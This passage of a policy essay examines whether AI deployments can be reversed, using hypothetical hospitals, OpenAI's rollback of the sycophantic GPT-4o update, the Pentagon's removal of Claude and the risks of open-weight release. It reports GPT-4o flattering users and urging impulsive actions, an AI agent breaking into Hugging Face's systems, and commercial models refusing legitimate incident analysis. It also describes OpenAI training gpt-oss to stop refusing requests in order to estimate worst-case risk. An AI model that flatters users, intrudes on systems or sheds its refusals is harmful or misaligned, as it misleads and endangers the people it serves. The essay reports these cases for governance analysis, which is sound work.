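Over 24 months, the hospital group's daily capacity falls by 300 referrals. If the loss is steady, capacity falls by 12.5 referrals a month and drops below the group's limit of 900 after eight months. If a fault takes three months to notice and managers need another month to decide, the group meets the condition with almost four months to spare. But if the fault takes a year to notice, as the accounting firm's missing step did, the group fails the condition. Cutting the withdrawal time from an hour to a minute would not change either result.

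A deployment can meet the condition for obvious faults and fail it for subtle ones, so a regulator would have to specify which faults the condition covers. The condition also doesn't measure the damage done before withdrawal, only whether withdrawal is still affordable.

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had to withdraw an update in April 2025, and its timeline shows a case where the condition was easily met. The update made the model GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), events went as follows:

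- **24–25 April (Thursday and Friday):** OpenAI released the update in stages.
- **27 April (Sunday):** After two days of monitoring, staff were sure that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the model's standing instructions as a quick fix.
- **28 April (Monday):** OpenAI began a full return to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because staff wanted to keep the service stable.

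The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) adds that free users got the old version back first, with paying users due to follow later on 29 April. About five days passed between the first release and full withdrawal. Detection took about three days, the decision less than one and the withdrawal about one.

Users had relied on the previous version until a few days earlier, so they could return to it with little difficulty, and entrenchment was not a serious threat. That makes this an easy case, but it still supports the premise that some faults appear only in use. The results from OpenAI's automated tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update before release seemed to like it. A few expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead with the release.

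The users' approval suggests that satisfaction scores can miss this kind of fault. People often enjoy flattery, so a developer that relies mainly on those scores may take a long time to detect it. OpenAI found the fault within days, but a weaker version might have lasted much longer. The rollback also did not undo anything users had done before it, and OpenAI acknowledged that the model had been urging impulsive actions.

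### Turning the scores into a decision

The simplest rule is a single threshold. A small-scale example comes from *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026), which describes a system that lets AI repair faults in online services. It gives each proposed repair a score,

score = 1 − (*B* / *B*max) × (1 − *r*).

Here *B* is the repair's blast radius, or how much of the service it could disrupt, and *B*max is the largest among the repairs being considered. The number *r* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how easily people can undo that type of repair. It is 0.90 for returning to an earlier configuration and 0.10 for a restart, based on 30 past recoveries. A repair that scores at least 0.6 goes ahead automatically, and a human reviews the rest.

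Under this formula, adding a worse option to the list can raise an action's score. Suppose a restart has a blast radius of 10, the largest on the list. It scores 0.10 and goes to a human. If an option with a blast radius of 40 is added, the restart's score rises to 0.78 and the restart goes ahead automatically, although it is as risky as before.

Other formulas would avoid that fault, but any combined score lets strength on one metric make up for weakness on another. The hospital group's one-hour withdrawal could offset its loss of staff capacity. Setting a separate minimum for each metric prevents this, but the gate would then refuse more systems. The minimums would also be partly arbitrary. A fallback capacity of 89 per cent is hardly different from 91, and Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, point to a lack of stable scientific consensus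 about managing the risks of the most capable general-purpose systems.

A graded rule avoids the sharp cut-off by requiring stronger safety evidence when a deployment is less reversible. In the worked example from Gans's model, full release is the best choice up to a chance of harm of about 0.49 for a reversible system, but only up to about 0.21 for an irreversible one. A developer could still release a system that is hard to withdraw, but would first have to show that it is much less likely to be harmful than a reversible system would need to be.

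Waghmare and Sufi propose a graded rule for single actions. An agent may act freely if the action changes nothing, and must report the action afterwards if it can restore the earlier state exactly. If it can only compensate for the effect, it must ask first or stay within an agreed budget. If recovery is difficult, it must ask every time, and if the effect is irreversible, it may never act on its own.

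Such a rule can be a burden. A version of it without the budget, applied to records of 1,209 agent runs in which nobody was attacking the system, would have interrupted them 1,904 times. Only 119 of the 770 successful runs would have gone through without a request for approval. These are projections from old records of one model, so they do not show how people would have responded to the requests.

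A graded rule also needs an estimate of the chance of harm from every system that is not fully reversible. Collingridge wanted to rely less on this kind of forecast.

The third form of rule is a permission that expires unless the developer renews it. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes something close, a certificate that regulators can suspend or revoke at any time. They could do so after a serious incident, if the evidence behind the certificate proved wrong or incomplete, if the system changed beyond its approved scope, or if the regulators changed their thresholds. None of these need happen at the hospital group, where staff lose their skills while the system works as intended, so the certificate could stay in force. With an expiry date, somebody would have to measure again even if none of these events had occurred.

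The length of the permission matters because a deployment can fall below the limit between renewals. If permission lasts six months, the hospital group passes its first renewal with a capacity of 925 and fails its second with 850, four months after it fell below the limit. It would be better to test at each renewal whether the deployment will still pass at the next one. At six months the regulator could already project a capacity of 850 from the trend, and could require regular practice without the model while the staff still have most of their skills.

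A failed renewal should not always lead to withdrawal. Ending access after two years would leave the hospital group handling 700 referrals a day without the system, which the gate was meant to prevent. The regulator might instead forbid any wider deployment and set a deadline for rebuilding the fallback.

Of the three, the expiring permission deals best with the weakness of launch scores, and it can include graded conditions. It also takes the most work to run, since users would have to hold drills and report the results for as long as they kept the system.

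### Buhai's reversibility certificate

The economist Sebastian Buhai (2025), in *Real Option AI*, proposes that policymakers certify how reversible AI products are. A developer would earn the certificate by keeping earlier versions, building features that staff can switch off separately, and releasing changes to a few users first. Buhai warns that the certificate is useful only if it is based on practical tests, and suggests three: how long a rollback takes, how well the product is isolated from other systems, and whether outsiders can audit it.

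His argument for the certificate is about debt. In his model, an AI company improves its product through cheap, reversible patches and through expensive changes of direction, which he calls pivots. A company with heavy debts may put off a pivot that would be worth making, because its owners would pay for it while its lenders took part of the gain. If the company then defaults, whoever takes it over can still make the change, at some switching cost. Buhai proves that the value lost because of debt is at most

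E[e^(−*rT*) × φ],

where *T* is the time until default, *r* is the interest rate, φ is the larger of the switching costs for a patch and a pivot, and E is the average over what might happen.

For example, suppose the switching cost φ is €100 million, the interest rate is 5 per cent, and the company has a one-in-five chance of defaulting in exactly five years and otherwise never defaults. Then debt can destroy at most 0.2 × 0.78 × €100 million, or about €16 million. If more modular engineering halves the switching cost, the maximum falls to about €8 million.

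This result concerns the ceiling on a loss. Buhai also argues that lowering the ceiling raises total value or leaves it unchanged, but that does not follow from the ceiling alone. If the actual loss in the example were €5 million, it could stay there while the ceiling fell from €16 million to €8 million. He describes how researchers could test the model's predictions using companies' release notes and safety reports, but has not yet run the tests.

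Buhai's model does not show that reversible products are safer. He counts only the value to the company and its buyers, so harm to a patient from a wrong referral is left out. His switching cost is also what a new owner pays to change the product, whereas a reversibility gate would measure what users would lose without the product. A company could make its AI system very easy for a new owner to modify while its customers forgot how to work without it. His tests would help measure time to withdraw and dependent systems, but not fallback capacity or restoration.

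### How far current rules go

Neither the EU and Australian rules below nor OpenAI's published criteria make release depend on whether people could reverse it. Where reversibility appears, it mostly helps decide which risks deserve attention.

Under Article 7 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can add uses to the law's list of high-risk AI systems, which must meet stricter requirements. One of the eleven criteria it must weigh, in Article 7(2)(i), is how easily people can correct or reverse the outcome. Harm to health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible, so a mistake that harmed the hospital's patients would not qualify even if the hospital could refer them again. Another criterion is whether people depend on the outcome because they cannot reasonably opt out.

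These criteria classify whole categories of use and do not require anyone to test whether a particular system can be withdrawn. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the start of the high-risk rules for uses on the list to 2 December 2027, but left Article 7 unchanged.

For the most capable general-purpose models, there is also the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the Act. Companies that follow it list the risks their model could pose to society at large. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, one factor they consider is whether the damage would be difficult or impossible to reverse. Here too, reversibility helps to identify a risk, and it refers to the damage rather than the deployment.

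OpenAI uses the idea in much the same way. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that OpenAI tracks a dangerous capability if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". The *Preparedness Framework* sets out the safeguards such capabilities require and how OpenAI will check that those safeguards are sufficient. A model with strong safeguards could meet that standard even if its users could not manage without it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company's practices fit Californian and European rules and keeps the earlier framework as the foundation.

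The April 2025 rollback led OpenAI to tighten its release process. It promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even without precise measurements. Its list of improvements covers better testing, earlier feedback from volunteers and clearer announcements, but no test of how quickly it could withdraw a model or what users would do without it.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have safety frameworks of their own, and the answer could be different for them.

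Australia comes closest to asking for a workable way to reverse a deployment. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 36* says government agencies should have a full rollback strategy that protects their data. They should also have the system return automatically to its last stable version after critical failures they have defined in advance, while staff decide how to respond to other failures. But the criteria say only what agencies "should" do, and they cover only withdrawing the system, so an agency could meet all of them even if its staff no longer knew how to do the work.

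## Why the most useful systems are the hardest to withdraw

After two years, the hospital group in the example fails four of its five reversibility tests, mainly because the model worked well. Managers connected other systems to it because they trusted its referrals, and clerks stopped doing the work by hand because they seldom needed to. If the model had been mediocre, people would have used it less and the group could have withdrawn it easily.

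The better a system is, the more people build on it, and the more disruption its removal causes. A score that falls as this disruption grows will therefore tend to fall as usefulness rises. This is a serious objection to a reversibility gate, because a regulator who relied on such a score could end up approving products that few people want and blocking the ones that help most.

### Benefit forgone and lock-in loss

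The loss from removing a system has two parts, which the objection treats as one. If the hospital group lost the model, it would drop from 1,500 referrals a day to 700, a loss of 800. Of these, 500 are benefit forgone, the gain that users give up by returning to the pre-adoption level of 1,000. The other 300 are lock-in loss, the shortfall below that level.

Two more hypothetical hospitals show why the difference matters. Hospital B has a better model and makes its staff practise working without it. Hospital C has a weak model, but its staff have forgotten the old method.

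| Referrals a day | Before | With the model | After withdrawal | Benefit forgone | Lock-in loss | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital group | 1,000 | 1,500 | 700 | 500 | 300 | 800 |
| Hospital B | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Hospital C | 1,000 | 1,050 | 800 | 50 | 200 | 250 |

After withdrawal, B returns to where it began, after handling twice as many referrals while it had the model. C gained 50 referrals a day from the model and ends up 200 a day below where it began. Yet measuring only the total loss makes B look worst and C look best.

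Only lock-in loss should count against a deployment. Losing a system's benefits when it is withdrawn is no reason to refuse its release, because refusal would forgo the same benefits from the start.

In the earlier worked example from Gans's model of AI adoption, releasing a reversible system is better than holding it back if the chance of harm is below about 0.49. That threshold already accounts for the benefit society loses when it withdraws the system. If a regulator counted that loss again when assessing how hard the system is to withdraw, the threshold would fall to 0.40. For a system twice as useful and equally damaging, the correct threshold is 0.79 and the mistaken one is 0.58. Doubling the benefit therefore more than doubles the range of probabilities of harm at which the regulator would wrongly refuse release.

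Two of the five metrics, fallback capacity and restoration, avoid this mistake because they use the level before adoption as their standard, so the 500 extra referrals do not affect them. The count of dependent systems is still prone to it, because nine connected systems may mean either that the hospital group cannot withdraw the model or that it found nine good uses for the model's output. A better count would include only the systems that would work worse without the model than they did before adoption.

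Lock-in loss comes partly from usefulness, because people who rely on a good tool lose practice. But it is a real harm, and an organisation can reduce it without making the tool worse, as Hospital B does.

Lock-in loss also has to be weighed against what users gained. If the hospital group handled an extra 500 referrals a day for two years, it gained about 365,000 referrals. If it then lost the model and recovered steadily over nine months, it would fall about 41,000 short of its old level. The net gain would be about 324,000 referrals, but this figure leaves out the cost of retraining and any harm from the fault that led to the withdrawal.

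Benefit forgone still matters because it makes people slow to withdraw a system. Managers who stand to lose 500 referrals a day have a reason to doubt the evidence of a fault and ask for more time. In the earlier timing example, the group had almost four months to spare, so it would act too late if the managers took six months to decide instead of one. A regulator should leave benefit forgone out of the cost of withdrawal but include it when forecasting how long the decision will take.

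### Separating the two before release

Before release, a regulator can take the 1,000 from the group's records and estimate the 1,500 from a short trial, but the 700 does not exist yet.

A longer trial could give an early estimate. Suppose the hospital group randomly picks two teams of ten clerks, and each team handles 200 referrals a day by hand. One team uses the model for six months and handles 300 a day, while the other continues by hand at 200. The managers then take the model away and give both teams similar work. If the first team now handles 185 a day and the other still handles 200, the model's benefit was 100 a day and the lock-in loss after six months is 15. The comparison team is needed because the old method may get better or worse over those six months.

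Such a trial would still miss effects that occur only when the whole organisation changes over, when experienced clerks might leave or managers might throw out the old forms. The result also depends on whose losses the trial counts. Suppose a nearby clinic that handled 200 referrals a day closes because the hospital group now has room for its patients. The region handled 1,200 referrals a day before the model and would handle 700 after the model's withdrawal. The region's lock-in loss is 500 referrals a day, although the hospital group's own records show a loss of 300.

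People may not cooperate with a trial either. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had this problem when it tried to measure how much AI speeds up experienced developers. The developers listed tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly chose the ones they could use AI for. In the first study, from February to June 2025, tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI. The second began in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first study, and covered more than 800 tasks.

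This time METR concluded that it could not rely on the result. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the developers said they held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. More developers than before refused to take part, and one participant completed none of the tasks for which METR had ruled out AI. In the remaining data, AI cut the time per task by 18 per cent for the returning developers and 4 per cent for the new ones, but neither figure was clearly different from zero. METR thinks the true gain is probably larger, since the missing tasks are the ones where developers expected AI to help most.

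The developers' comments suggest preference more than lost ability. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours and that would take 20 hours by hand, which means the developer could still do it without AI. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. METR had also cut its pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably played a part because developers gave up less money by refusing.

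Still, the study cannot rule out that the developers lost some ability. METR compared work done with AI to work done without it in the same period, which measures benefit forgone. Measuring lock-in loss would require comparing the developers' current unaided speed with their speed before they adopted AI, because the job that now takes 20 hours without AI might once have taken 15.

METR is considering giving developers fixed tasks instead of letting them choose. The same change would help a reversal drill, because if clerks at the hospital group could keep the hardest referrals out of the drill, fallback capacity would look better than it is. Unlike METR, an employer can require its staff to take part.

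### The Pentagon's removal of Claude

In 2026 the American military had to give up Claude, an AI model that many of its staff valued. Anthropic, which makes Claude, had signed a contract with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Claude was the first model the Pentagon approved for classified networks, where staff used it mainly to sift and summarise intelligence. Palantir, a defence software company, built Claude into its Maven Smart System, which militaries use for intelligence analysis and targeting.

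Anthropic would not allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reports that, during the dispute, a Pentagon official admitted it would be hard to replace Claude quickly because rival companies "are just behind" in specialised government work. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, later described the leadership's shock at realising how much it depended on one supplier with no alternative (Fortune, 2026).

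At the end of February, President Trump ordered the federal government to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. A memo of 6 March told commanders to remove the products within 180 days, even from systems for nuclear weapons and missile defence. According to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*, the one exception is for mission-critical work where "no viable alternative exists", which lets the most entrenched uses continue longest.

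Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that changing the model itself takes minutes, and a source close to Palantir called the swap simple. The surrounding work was slower. Technicians had to disconnect each integration separately, and any replacement needed security approval before it could be used on a classified system. Staff had also learned by trial and error where Claude tended to go wrong. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, worried that staff would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones.

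Air Force Times reported that Maven contained many prompts and automated workflows built with Anthropic's programming tool, and that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the software. Joe Saunders, who runs a government contractor, estimated that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. The newspaper also reported that some staff were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still creating workflows with Claude. One federal agency's chief information officer planned to delay in the hope of a settlement. Elsewhere, people had gone back to searching data by hand in programs such as Excel.

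The military also kept using Claude in the war with Iran. In mid-March the Pentagon's AI chief said it would take more than a month even to begin moving those operations off Claude, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Some users found it easier to leave. McNamee reported that defence technology companies were dropping Claude while the military waited for a replacement.

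The original deadline was 27 August, counting six months from Hegseth's announcement, or 2 September, counting 180 days from the March memo. A second memo, dated 2 April, restarted the count and moved the deadline to 29 September. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) found that the Air Force took until 21 May to issue its own order, which was less than a page long. On 9 July its research laboratory told contractors to find and report every use of Anthropic's products by 1 August and remove them a month later. Even finding them was difficult, because software companies build on one another's products and a customer may not know that an application relies on Claude. Any gate that counts dependent systems faces the same problem, since these contractors were struggling to count theirs under a direct order.

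On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other models and that Maven had moved months earlier. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also quotes him as saying that Maven's users liked the newest version of ChatGPT much better than Claude. A month later Shyam Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, said that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Both men have reasons to say that the replacement went well, and neither published any measurements.

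The dispute continues. A federal appeals court upheld the ban in September, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The vote was 2–1, and on 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) argued on 20 November that the full court would probably grant one. If Anthropic ultimately wins, a judge could order agencies to undo much of the removal.

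### What kind of cost the Pentagon paid

The removal took about seven months, less than Saunders's estimate of 12 to 18. The Pentagon may have hurried the approvals, or putting a new model into an approved system may take less work than certifying a new system. But seven months is a long time to keep using a dangerous product. The March memo called Anthropic's AI an unacceptable risk, yet the military went on using it in a war. If Claude had developed a serious fault, the Pentagon would have had to either keep using it despite the fault or give it up before a replacement was ready.

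Most of the costs in these reports are switching costs, the cost of getting the same benefit from another supplier, rather than benefit forgone or lock-in loss. The Pentagon's costs were mainly of this kind, because it replaced Claude with systems from several vendors and kept using AI. An organisation usually accepts a switching cost only if doing without the benefit would cost more. A high switching cost is therefore often another sign of a useful system, and a gate that counted it in full would repeat the mistake of counting benefit forgone.

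Going without AI might have been far worse. Sankar said that planning 1,000 strikes once took 50 people two weeks and that one person can now do it in four hours. Assuming 40-hour weeks, that cuts 4,000 hours of work to four. Sankar sells the software, but if his claim is even roughly right, going without it would mean giving up an enormous benefit, whether or not the planners had lost any skill.

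The reports contain almost no evidence about lock-in loss. Staff who went back to Excel were slower than they had been with Claude, but nobody seems to have measured whether they were also slower than before they had Claude.

The case also doesn't prove that Claude was hard to remove because it was useful. Many staff thought it was the best model available, and one contractor said that Grok, a rival from xAI, often gave inconsistent answers to the same query. But Claude was also the only model cleared for classified systems, so it would have been hard to replace even if it had been mediocre. The speed of the change after other models gained approval suggests that being the only approved model mattered a great deal. Michael called it a mistake to have relied on a single model, whatever the merits of the dispute.

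### The retirement of GPT-4o

A model can be hard to withdraw even when its developer has a more capable one ready. When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o, the previous main model, from the menu in its ChatGPT app. Many users objected, some because they preferred the older model's warmer style. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice. It said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day. ChatGPT had around 800 million weekly users in late 2025, so that share could still mean several hundred thousand people. If the percentage counts all users, it also understates demand, because people on the free plan could no longer select GPT-4o. If one user in twenty was paying, 0.1 per cent of all users would be 2 per cent of those who had the choice.

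The sycophantic update of April 2025 had been much easier to withdraw, but users had been using that version for less than a week. By August they had used GPT-4o for almost 15 months, and OpenAI needed another six months to retire it from the app.

This fits the view that systems become entrenched over time, but fits less well with the claim that the most capable systems are the hardest to withdraw. OpenAI described GPT-5 as the better model, but some people valued GPT-4o for its manner, which the more capable model did not reproduce. A regulator who used test scores to judge how easily GPT-4o could be replaced would have expected almost no resistance.

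Complaints alone do not show lock-in loss, and neither did the evidence from METR's developers. Some users said they needed time to move their work to another model, which is a switching cost. Others missed a product they liked. It is harder to say how the loss affected people who had come to depend on the product emotionally, and a count of daily users does not measure that.

### Interchangeable models and maintained fallbacks

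Supporters of a gate can reply that usefulness need not lead to entrenchment. If an organisation can replace one model with another, it can give up even an excellent one with little disruption. Suppose the hospital group keeps a second model ready that would let it handle 1,400 referrals a day. Withdrawing the first model would then reduce the group's capacity by 100 referrals a day instead of 800.

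The Pentagon case partly supports this reply. The department now lets developers of AI applications choose among models from several companies. On its separate portal for general staff, Grok and ChatGPT joined Google's Gemini at the end of August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Removing any one of these models should be easier than removing Claude was. Sankar says that the ability to switch models is also driving Palantir's commercial growth, so some customers seem willing to pay for it even without a gate.

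But the Pentagon built its alternatives after the order, while Claude was still running. Its experience shows that a large organisation can become less dependent on one model within months, but not that a fallback would have worked if Claude had disappeared overnight. Switching models may also leave some users worse off for reasons that have little to do with the models. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems, because the government portal did not yet allow AI agents or access to email.

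A second model doesn't help if both have the same fault, or if the problem lies in using AI for the work at all. In either case the hospital group would be back to 700 referrals a day. Having several models could make this worse, because managers who feel safe from losing any one of them may see less reason to keep staff in practice. The group could then report a fallback capacity of 140 per cent by counting the second model, while its staff could do only 70 per cent of the old work. A gate should therefore require two fallback figures, one with other models available and one without any AI.

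Raising the second figure takes regular practice without the model, which reduces the benefit. Suppose the hospital group keeps 50 clerks, who each handle 30 referrals a day with the model and 20 without it. If each clerk works one day in ten by hand, the group handles 50 fewer referrals a day on average, a tenth of what it gains from the model. If the model let each clerk handle 60 a day, the same practice would mean 200 fewer. That is still a tenth of the gain, but managers would notice it more, and they would be most tempted to skip practice where the model was most useful.

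Giving up 50 referrals a day to avoid a lock-in loss of 300 might be worthwhile if withdrawal is reasonably likely. It is unknown whether one day of practice in ten would maintain the clerks' skills. The Pentagon, METR and GPT-4o cases do not help answer this, because none involved testing people who had kept in practice.

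## What the gate would block, and whether limits on scale would do better

If the most useful systems tend to be the hardest to withdraw, a gate could block a small share of deployments and still block most of the value. Suppose a regulator reviews 100 deployments. Ten are worth 50 units each to society and the other 90 are worth 2 each, for a total of 680 units. If the gate blocks eight of the more valuable deployments and nine of the others, it blocks 17 per cent of the deployments but 61 per cent of the value (8 × 50 + 9 × 2 = 418 units).

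These values leave out any harm the systems might do. The refusals are worthwhile only if the 17 deployments would have caused more than 418 units of expected harm, or about 25 each. If each had a one-in-ten chance of a serious fault, the average fault would have to do about 246 units of damage, almost five times the benefit of the best deployment. That much damage is believable for a system that could cause a disaster, but not for most office software. Harm that ordinary safety tests would have prevented does not count towards the 418.

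Much of the lost value may come from a badly designed score. Suppose six of the eight valuable deployments are like Hospital B, with a large benefit forgone but no lock-in loss. A score that tracked only lock-in loss would let those six through. It might also block three more minor deployments like Hospital C, where a weak model left staff unable to do their old work.

| What the score counts | Valuable refused | Minor refused | Deployments blocked | Value blocked | Harm to prevent, per refusal |
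|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost of withdrawal | 8 of 10 | 9 of 90 | 17% | 418 (61%) | 25 |
| Lock-in loss alone | 2 of 10 | 12 of 90 | 14% | 124 (18%) | 9 |

With the better score, the gate blocks about the same share of value as of deployments, and its refusals have to prevent 70 per cent less harm to be justified. But this assumes that most valuable systems do not leave their users worse off. If useful systems also cause the most loss of skill, a better score would help much less.

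### Other costs of a gate

Approved deployments also lose some of their value, because their users have to maintain fallbacks. The 86 deployments that pass under the better score are worth 556 units. If staff practice used up a tenth of that, as in the hospital example, the loss would be about 56 units, almost half the loss from refusals. It would be smaller if some of the systems replaced no human skill.

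Delay also reduces the benefits. If each deployment brings its benefits evenly over five years, a three-month review of all 100 would lose a twentieth of their value, or 34 units. But a refusal loses less if the developer can fix the problem, because a valuable deployment that returns after a year loses 10 units instead of 50.

A gate may also favor rivals that do not have to pass one. If customers switch to an equally good foreign system, they get much the same benefits and the same lock-in, so the gate mostly moves revenue abroad. The gate makes things worse if the foreign system is less safe.

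The last harm is to people who depend on a system that fails a later review. When the hospital group loses its model, patients wait longer while staff retrain. Losing a system can also hurt users who are emotionally attached to it, as some were to GPT-4o. A gate could make these losses more common, because a regulator who believes a system is easy to withdraw may order withdrawals more readily.

### Open-weight models

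Open-weight models are the hardest case for the gate. A strict gate would block all of them, because developers cannot recall copies that other people have downloaded. It would block a small translation model as well as one that could help criminals attack a power grid.

Supporters of release argue that people with their own copy of a model can keep confidential data on their own machines, inspect and adapt the model, and continue using it if the supplier closes down. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) describes an incident in July 2026 in which an AI agent broke into the systems of the hosting site Hugging Face. The company's staff tried to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. The commercial models they tried first refused because the records contained real attack commands. Staff completed the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model running on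 their own servers.

This is a single incident, and Hugging Face did not name the models that refused, but it shows a problem with a strict gate. An open-weight model on an organisation's own servers is a fallback that no supplier can take away, so a gate that blocked all such models could make hosted models harder to give up.

Supporters of restriction reply that a developer gives up control of every downloaded copy, so a mistaken release is permanent. They add that withholding a model gives defenders time to prepare.

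Commey tests this last argument with a mathematical model. Withholding an AI system delays only people who cannot get something similar elsewhere. Well-funded attackers might steal a model's weights or use a foreign one, while the volunteers who maintain much of the world's software might have to wait. If a group finds a substitute at a constant rate of λ per year, the chance that it has not found one after *t* years is e^(−λ*t*).

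In Commey's main example, λ, the yearly rate at which a group finds a substitute for the model, is 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders. After one year, the attackers have a 39 per cent chance of still lacking a substitute, and the defenders 50 per cent. Releasing the weights at the start would therefore help defenders more, if both groups found the model equally useful. If the rates were instead 0.2 for attackers and 1.5 for defenders, the chances would be 82 and 22 per cent, and release would help attackers almost four times as much as defenders. Opportunistic attackers, who have little skill or money, would rarely find a substitute, so they would gain nearly the full capability from a release, though safeguards that an expert can remove may still deter them.

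Commey then compares four policies by adding up their benefits and harms over time. Open release also carries a one-off cost for irreversibility, set at 0.38 in the main example for a release with safeguards. Higher scores are better:

| Policy | Score in the main example | Share of 2,048 sets of assumptions in which it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Early access for selected defenders, then public release | −1.07 | 31% |
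| Immediate open release with safeguards | −1.11 | 44% |
| Controlled access through the developer | −1.46 | 18% |
| Immediate open release with few safeguards | −1.96 | 7% |

Here irreversibility is a penalty that other considerations can outweigh, whereas under a strict gate it would be decisive. In the main example, controlled access would beat immediate release with safeguards only if the penalty almost doubled, to about 0.73.

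These results do not settle the dispute, because Commey chose the inputs for illustration rather than estimating them from data. The percentages are shares of the cases tested, not probabilities. When Commey widened the ranges, controlled access came out best in 32 per cent of cases and safeguarded release in 33 per cent. In the main set of assumptions, the penalty for irreversibility in a safeguarded release ranges from 0.15 to 0.65. Someone who fears a catastrophe would set it much higher and would probably favour controlled access.

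Commey cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, which found in July 2026 that on cybersecurity tasks the best open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months in 2025. A national gate that held a model back for a year might therefore achieve little, since it could not stop a foreign laboratory from publishing a similar one. But not everyone can run a published model. The Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026 and recommends running it on at least 64 specialised chips, which many attackers and most small defenders do not have.

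### OpenAI's worst-case testing

A developer can also collect evidence about a particular model before releasing it, as OpenAI did in August 2025 for gpt-oss, its open-weight model. Developers had usually tested whether the version they planned to release would refuse dangerous requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that these tests are not enough, because attackers can retrain an open model.

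The researchers therefore tried to build the most dangerous version of gpt-oss they could. They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise and a computing budget of millions of dollars but could not build such a model from scratch. They first trained the model to stop refusing requests, which did not make it less capable. They then trained it to do as well as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

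According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the tests had to determine whether an attacker could raise the model to the capability level OpenAI classes as "High", and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. OpenAI's internal safety advisers concluded that even the retrained model fell short of High. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored about as well as gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues gave this comparison more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases, because the company could do so little once the weights were public. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

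A regulator could ask for similar evidence instead of refusing all open weights. The team may even have overestimated the added risk, because it did not retrain the rival models in its comparison the same way. But the weights will still be available when the tests are out of date, and a training method invented years later will work on copies downloaded in 2025.

Comparing each release with existing models also allows risk to grow in small steps. If every release makes the best open model 3 per cent more capable, no single release looks significant, but ten add 34 per cent. OpenAI's first question guards against this because the High threshold stays fixed when another company publishes a model. A regulator that used only the second question would lack this protection.

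### A speed limit on scaling

A gate that can only approve or refuse a system rules out partial release, which a cap on scale would allow. In the worked example from Gans's model, partial release was the best choice for an irreversible system with a middling chance of harm. If the eight valuable deployments that the first gate refused could run at a fifth of full size, society would keep 80 of their 400 units while people learned more about them.

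Koh and Sanguanmoo make a mathematical case for such a cap. In their model, a technology is either beneficial or harmful, and at first nobody knows which. A firm decides in each period how far to scale it up. The firm learns from scaling and as time passes, and it may learn things the regulator does not. It is also too eager to scale, either because it bears only part of the harm or because it takes an outsized share of the gains. The regulator can use taxes, caps or both, but does not know what the firm will learn or exactly how the firm's interests differ from society's.

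One proposed limit on scale is an adaptive speed limit, a cap that the regulator revises as it learns more. The regulator sets the cap at the scale it would choose for the technology if it controlled the firm but had only its own information. The firm can choose any scale up to the cap and pays no tax. If it has stayed below the cap, it may scale up to the current limit at once.

The first theorem is that no other policy has a better worst case. If the firm has no private information, the regulator can do no better than choose the path itself, so no policy can guarantee a better result than that path gives. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the speed limit still achieves this guarantee when the firm knows more than the regulator. A firm that is too eager to scale will stay below the limit only if it has a good reason for caution, and society then gains from its caution too.

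The second theorem concerns whether the regulator would stick to the policy. Some policies give a regulator reasons to change the rules partway through, and a firm that expects this can act strategically to get better terms. If the technology has only a finite number of possible levels, the speed limit is the only policy that has the best worst-case outcome and never gives the regulator a reason to switch. It therefore works even if the regulator cannot commit to it in advance.

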